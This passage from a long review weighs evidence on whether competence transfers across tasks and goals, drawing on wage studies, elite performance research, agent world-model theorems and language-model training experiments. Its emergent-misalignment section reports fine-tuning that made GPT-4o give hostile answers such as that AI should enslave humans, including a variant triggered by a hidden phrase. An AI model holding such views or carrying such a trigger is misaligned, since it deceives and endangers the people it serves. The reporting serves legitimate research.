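| **Salesperson** | .2 | .7 | .1 | .33 |

A mechanic with ten years of experience would carry the equivalent of 9.8 years into electrical work but only 3.3 into sales. The researcher can then test whether experience weighted this way predicts wages. The method applies Thorndike's idea of identical elements to whole careers. It avoids the old complaint of circularity because the researcher lists the tasks before looking at the wages.

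*How general is human capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) used detailed data on the tasks in German occupations and concluded that skills are more portable than economists had thought. People tended to move to occupations with similar tasks, and the longer they had worked, the more similar the tasks in their old and new occupations were. Task-specific human capital accounted for up to 52% of overall wage growth. An earlier draft (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) reported that this kind of human capital was especially important for university graduates.

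The 52% is the highest of their estimates, and it is hard to tell how much people lose when they move to a very different occupation, because few surgeons, for example, become farmers, and those who do are probably unusual. Experienced workers move to more similar occupations, perhaps because they have more to lose, but young people are also still finding out what suits them, so they would try more varied jobs even if all skills were portable.

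People who resign usually have a better offer, so their wages may rise even if much of their skill goes to waste. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying people who lost their jobs. Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, used American surveys of such workers from 1984 to 2000 and measured four basic skills that each job required. Wage losses depended more on whether the new job used a different mix of skills than on whether it belonged to a different occupation or industry. On this evidence, a welder whose new job had a different title but used a similar mix of skills would lose less than one whose new job used a different mix.

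But wages can fall without a loss of competence. Poletaev and Robinson found that the workers who changed their mix of skills had mostly gone to jobs that required much less skill. An engineer who loses a job and drives a taxi earns less, but hasn't forgotten any engineering. Part of the wage loss comes from skill that nobody is paying for, and part from skill that is no use in the new job. Neither part measures how much learning time the old skills save, because wages don't measure how long the engineer would take to learn the new work.

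The economist Bryan Caplan takes a more pessimistic view of transfer. In Bet On It's *Low Transfer of Learning*, he notes that many American high-school graduates have trouble working out what they would save on 140 gallons of oil at 5 cents off per gallon, yet Americans with poor arithmetic and reading do a wide variety of jobs competently. He attributes this to specialisation and practice, which is plausible and fits the children who could calculate at a market stall but not on paper. Even if he is right, Gathmann and Schönberg's results suggest that people often take a good deal of what they learned in one job to the next, because the jobs they move between have so much in common.

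All of this is evidence about tasks. A new occupation usually changes what people work with and do each day much more than it changes what they ultimately want. A mechanic who goes into sales probably still wants to support a family and be good at the job. If the mechanic's wages fall, it is probably because knowing about engines does not help much with customers, so the fall provides little evidence about how well skills would serve a new final goal.

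### Champions who practised something else

Some top performers first spent years on other activities, which might suggest that skills carry over further than the wage data imply. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, compared the best adults in several fields with those just below them. World-class athletes had practised their own sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes. On average, they had taken part in two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates in the sciences had more experience of other disciplines, professions and arts than winners of top national awards.

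World-class athletes had practised more outside their main discipline than national-class athletes, by .51 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, about 70% of world-class athletes would have done more such practice than the average national-class athlete. The corresponding differences were .58 in science and .39 in music. The music figure comes from 911 operas by 59 composers. Operas tended to be more successful if the composer had written more works across all genres, but less successful if the composer had already written many operas of the same kind.

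If practice at one sport improves performance in another, that is a kind of far transfer that training trials have rarely found. Güllich and colleagues suggest that varied practice may make people more adaptable learners, but they also offer two explanations that require no transfer. Children who try several sports have a better chance of finding the one that suits them, and children who don't specialise early may avoid injuries and burnout. For example, a girl who gives up tennis and swimming after discovering that she excels at rowing may have learned from them only that she prefers rowing. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

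There is also a dispute about whether the pattern reveals anything about how people become champions. Güllich and colleagues found that the very best adults had often performed less well when young than their closest rivals. For example, in a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who ranked in the world's top three were 48 rating points ahead of those ranked fourth to tenth at their peak, but had been 62 points behind at age 14. These findings don't by themselves show that early success holds people back.

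An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose there are 100 early stars and 1,000 other children.

| | Become world-class | Become national-class |
|---|---|---|
| **100 early stars** | 10 | 40 |
| **1,000 other children** | 10 | 20 |

If an early star were ten times as likely as another child to become world-class, it could still be true that only half of world-class adults were early stars, compared with two-thirds of national-class adults. A study of only these adults would find that early stardom went with slightly less success. The real figures are somewhat similar, since young athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach senior ones.

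Güllich and colleagues argue that statistical artefacts can't explain their results, because a narrow range of performance would weaken a correlation without reversing it. This answers the simplest form of the objection well, but other kinds of selection can reverse a correlation. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* demonstrates this with simulations and with long-term data from chess and athletics. The researcher Michel Nivard makes the same criticism in a passage quoted in *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne. The problem also applies to practice in other disciplines. A child who trains in three sports may be less likely to reach the elite, and those who do may be unusually gifted.

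Much of the evidence is also retrospective. Athletes have to recall how much they practised as children, and errors in their memory may partly explain why remembered practice predicts performance much better than logged practice does. Biographers also take more interest in a Nobel laureate's hobbies than in a less famous chemist's. No one assigned these people to practise one discipline or several. Even if practising several does help, a swimmer who takes up rowing is still trying to win races, so here too the task has changed more than the goal.

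### One skill for opposite ends

Some career changes come much closer to keeping the task and reversing the goal. A prosecutor who becomes a defence lawyer still questions witnesses and tries to persuade juries in the same courts, under the same rules of evidence, but now aims to get the defendant acquitted. Kevin Mitnick went to prison for breaking into computer systems and later ran a company that broke into its clients' systems to find their weak points. A tax inspector who becomes an adviser uses the same tax code to reduce people's tax bills.

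Wage studies will usually miss changes like these. Occupational statistics generally count prosecutors and defence lawyers together as lawyers, so a prosecutor who changed sides would not appear to have changed occupation. The similarity formula would also give the two jobs a value close to 1, because it compares only what people do at work, not whom they do it for.

Famous examples are not enough to show that people keep their skills when their aims change, since few people hear about the hackers who tried to become consultants and failed. A proper test would measure how much less practice people need in a new role because of their earlier experience. It could compare three groups of lawyers who are new to criminal defence: former prosecutors, commercial lawyers with equally long careers, and recent graduates. The measure would be how many cases each group needs before its members do as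 well as established defence lawyers. Raw acquittal rates would be misleading, because former prosecutors might attract richer clients or easier cases. However, some American courts have assigned defence lawyers more or less at random, which would allow a fair comparison.

The commercial lawyers are the important comparison because they already represent clients but have to learn a new task, while the former prosecutors know the task but have to reverse their goal. Years of looking for proof of guilt might make it hard for a former prosecutor to notice a reason for doubt, much as chess players who see a familiar checkmate can miss a quicker one. The former prosecutors should need at least as many cases as the commercial lawyers to learn criminal defense if competence is tied mainly to goals, and far fewer if it is tied mainly to tasks.

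## How far the human record carries over to artificial systems

Findings about transfer and general ability in people may not hold for artificial systems, which do not have the kind of brain that all people share. But researchers can train these systems in ways that nobody could train a person, and some of these experiments test the link between competence and goals more directly than the human studies do.

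### What people have in common

General cognitive ability is a pattern in how people differ. A person who is unusually good at arithmetic usually reads well too, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person and can't read at all. Adding enough calculators to a sample of people would erase or reverse the correlation between arithmetic and reading. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that doing well on IQ test puzzles correlates, at best, with one type of cognitive capacity in one species. Language models, programs that learn from text to predict what comes next, can score above the human average on these tests. Such a score is a reason to expect certain other abilities from a person, but there is much less reason to expect them from a model with the same score.

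People also share an evolutionary history. They learn to speak without lessons but find abstract logic hard, and nearly all of them want food, safety and company. Whether human skills turn out to depend on human goals or to be separable from them, the reason may be this history and not anything that holds for minds in general. Unlike a program that learns only to win at chess, our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators and raise children with one brain, which may have favoured abilities that serve several aims.

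Human life is also too short to practise everything, so people need transfer. Someone who practised eight hours a day for 60 years would reach about 175,000 hours, while a company running 1,000 copies of a program at once could accumulate that much in just over a week. A developer can often train a system directly on a new task, so a machine might be competent at thousands of tasks with hardly any transfer between them. Its range of abilities would then be poor evidence that it had a general capacity it could apply to a new goal.

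### The argument from selection

The differences between people and machines would matter less if some principle tied knowledge to goals in both. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that such a principle exists. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences for some options over others. In his account, organisms evolved internal mechanisms that reject bad actions before the actions can kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Perception works similarly, since a bat's echolocation distinguishes insects to catch from obstacles to avoid. On this view, knowledge and values evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

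Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs this connection because it faces too many possibilities to consider. A chess game of 60 turns allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. A 500-word answer, with 10,000 words to choose from at each position, could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. An agent that first built a neutral model of the world and then calculated how well each option served its goal would never finish. Values solve this problem by marking a few things as relevant, so the agent can ignore the rest.

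He argues that language models do this by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. When a model continues a text, it tends to produce words that are plausible given what people have written, and people mostly write things their readers find both true and acceptable. He says there is zero chance that a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible will propose using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

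Another version of the argument starts from the claim that a mind can want only what it can represent. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a better job, because it has no concept of a job. Selection also shapes goals and beliefs together. Evolution favours animals that spread their genes, but what the animals want is food and mates, and they have the kind of knowledge that helps them get these. Reinforcement learning also selects behaviour by its results, since it makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. If this argument is right, training can produce only those combinations of beliefs and goals that did well under its rewards.

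Both versions make it doubtful that anyone could build a mind by attaching an arbitrary goal to a neutral store of knowledge, but neither shows that intelligence requires particular goals. The worm's limits fall under the exception Bostrom already makes for very simple minds. A mind does need to ignore most possibilities, but one that wanted paperclips could have a sense of relevance suited to making them. Chess programs cope with the 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences by learning or calculating which positions are promising, and a program trained to lose could learn which positions are likely to lead to a loss.

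Heylighen's account of language models gives some support to the opposite view. He says that models have no drives of their own and get their goals from their users. If so, one body of knowledge serves millions of people who want different things. He also acknowledges that some users want to make bombs or write blackmail notes, and that training a model to refuse them does not always work. When the training fails, the model's knowledge serves aims that most of the people who wrote its training texts would have condemned.

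The argument from selection is stronger against an agent that switches goals. An agent whose sense of relevance developed for one goal may overlook what matters for another, like the farmer who never noticed how much firewood the orchard yields. A trained system might consist entirely of rules of thumb that fitted its training. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply that reinforcement learning can also produce planning inside a neural network, even if its designer didn't build in a planner. They expect very capable systems to plan because planning works for so many problems. They call their discussion somewhat speculative, since it concerns systems that do not yet exist, but part of their conclusion now has a mathematical basis.

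### What an agent with many goals has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume the environment has a finite number of states, and that each action the agent takes in a state leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent always knows which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other.

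A goal in this setting is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* has a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

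The theorem says that anyone who can see what such an agent does for different goals can work out the environment's probabilities. If p is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = .3 and δ = .1, the error is at most about .10 if the agent can handle goals with 51 sub-goals, and about .03 if it can handle 501. Even an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one would reveal the probability to within .03, if it maintained that success rate on goals with 4,501 sub-goals. An agent that is competent at long-term goals must therefore have accurate knowledge, even if it often fails.

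The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a switch opens a door with an unknown probability p, and the agent has to press it ten times. Its goal is either to take action L first and then see the door open at most r times, or to take action R first and then see it open more than r times. The first action commits the agent to one side of the bet. When r is 0, a good agent will usually bet on more than r openings, and when r is 10, it has to bet on at most r. If a perfect agent switches sides when r reaches 3, the median number of openings is 3, and p must be between about .27 and .36. More presses give a more precise estimate, and the same method works for every action in every state.

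The argument doesn't apply to an agent that is competent at only one goal, because that agent makes only one bet. For example, if r is always 9, an agent that takes action L every time will be right whenever p is below about 93%. Its behaviour is perfect for that goal but reveals almost nothing about the door. The agent may still know a great deal about the door, but its success doesn't prove it. Richens and colleagues note that recovering all the probabilities requires observing an agent's behaviour across several goals, although a few well-chosen goals are enough. The general reason, given by Nayebi (2026) in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, is that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

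Even an agent with many goals may not need to know how likely its actions are to work, if all the goals concern the very next step. To get to the kitchen in one move, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals reveals nothing about the size of the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nayebi has since proved a version that requires only good average performance and allows the agent to act partly at random. According to *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), an agent that plans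 well with a limited set of actions must have an accurate model of what those actions do, but it may not need an accurate model of anything else.

The theorem is the best theoretical support for the view that broad competence is separable from goals. The probabilities an agent must know about its environment are the same whatever its goal, and anyone who knows them can in principle work out how to pursue any well-defined goal there. Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to changes in the environment can require more knowledge than adapting to new goals, since the agent may need to know which variables cause which. This fits the experiment in which people adjusted better to new rewards than to new routes.

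The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that is already good at many goals, so it does not show that a specialist could change its goal. It shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, and they note that the agent may not use it to plan. An agent might therefore have everything it needs for a new goal and still fail, like the students who had read about the fortress and could not solve the tumour problem. The proof also assumes that the agent is given a goal each time it acts. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that an agent that isn't told its goal has to carry the information in its memory, and studies what that memory must contain.

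The bets are also artificial. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in. There is no time limit, so after the opening bet such an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has pressed the switch often enough. It has to know the odds to place the bet, but carrying it out takes no skill. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

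### One factor across many benchmarks

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests in the way psychologists analyse people's scores. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the analysis found a general factor. Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tended to score higher on this factor, though with diminishing returns. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI found a similar general dimension in the scores of leading models. It also found a second dimension, which separated models that were good at long computer tasks but weaker at mathematics and images from models with the opposite pattern.

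These factors have a simpler explanation than *g* does. A developer with more money can train a larger model on more text of every kind, which raises all the scores together. Many publicly available models are also modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models provide far fewer than 591 independent cases. As in mutualism, a common factor can appear without any single ability behind it. Because developers want their models to do well on all these tests, the scores, like school marks, provide little evidence about what happens when the goal changes.

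### Training on mathematics

Training experiments come closer to the human studies of transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics showed little benefit in other areas. The researchers then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Training it to imitate written solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers, also improved its performance in other areas.

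Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on six kinds of problem and found that how much training on one subject helps with another depends on the subject. The models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but they mostly had to practise logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables to improve at them. The first three subjects are common in the text language models first learn from, while the others are probably less so.

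One explanation is that reinforcement gets a model to use abilities it already has, much as a hint got people to use the story of the fortress. This would explain why the benefits reach subjects that are well covered in the model's training data and often go no further. It would also make a successful result weak evidence that training on mathematics strengthens reasoning in general. In all these experiments, the model's goal was still to give the right answer after the subject changed.

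### Emergent misalignment

In another experiment, researchers kept the task the same and changed its apparent purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a security flaw that nobody mentions. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

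The most informative comparison used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become hostile. Both models had practised writing the same code, so the difference must have come from the code's apparent purpose. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise.

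The model seems to have kept most of its abilities after the change. Betley and colleagues left incoherent answers out of their count, so the 20% includes only coherent ones. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the answers were hostile or harmful, and 99% were coherent. Coherence is a low standard of ability, but a model that had lost most of its knowledge would have struggled to meet it.

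These results count against Heylighen's claim that the values in human text will always guide a model. A few thousand examples changed the model's values but left much of its knowledge in place, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. The results also count against the idea that a designer can replace one goal and leave everything else unchanged. Nobody had trained the model to want power over people, but learning one harmful habit changed its answers on many other subjects, perhaps because in human writing a person who secretly harms a customer is also likely to be malicious in other ways. The values appear to be more closely connected to each other than to the model's abilities.

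There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Most answers from the retrained GPT-4o were still harmless, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model built for programming, gave hostile answers only about 5% of the time. An answer to a question about ruling the world may also reflect a role the model has learned to play rather than an aim it would pursue over weeks. The models date from 2024, and the effect may well be larger or smaller in current ones.

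### Strange intelligence

Comparisons like these use words such as "general" and "narrow" that come from discussions of human ability and may not fit artificial systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment. But there is no agreed list of goals and environments, and no right way to weight them. Suppose one system scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for vision, and another scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the first system averages 6 and the second 5.5. If vision counts double, the first averages 5 and the second about 5.7. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that nobody can rank all minds on one scale without making arbitrary choices, and that there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence.

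Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and artificial intelligence "strange", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't. Changes to a picture too small for a person to see can make an image-recognition program confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics take such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind that doesn't. They cite Ilyas and colleagues, who found that programs fooled in this way were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. A single absurd failure, or success on one kind of test, is therefore only weak evidence about whether a system has broad ability.

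The argument about weights is strongest when abilities are unrelated. If systems that are good at mathematics are usually good at vision too, most sensible weights will give a similar ranking. The general factor suggests that this is often true among language models, but it is not true of comparisons between a language model and a chess program or an octopus. So "more capable" can have a fairly clear meaning within a family of similar systems but little meaning across all minds.

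The objection also affects the orthogonality thesis, which refers to "any level of intelligence" as if minds could be placed on a scale. The thesis can be restated without a scale, as the claim that more or less any set of abilities could serve more or less any final goal. Researchers could test part of that claim even on a system with a strange kind of intelligence, without deciding whether it is general. They could take a chess program trained to win, retrain a copy to lose, and compare how long this takes with how long an untrained copy needs to learn to lose. The time saved would show how much of the program's competence carried over to the opposite goal.
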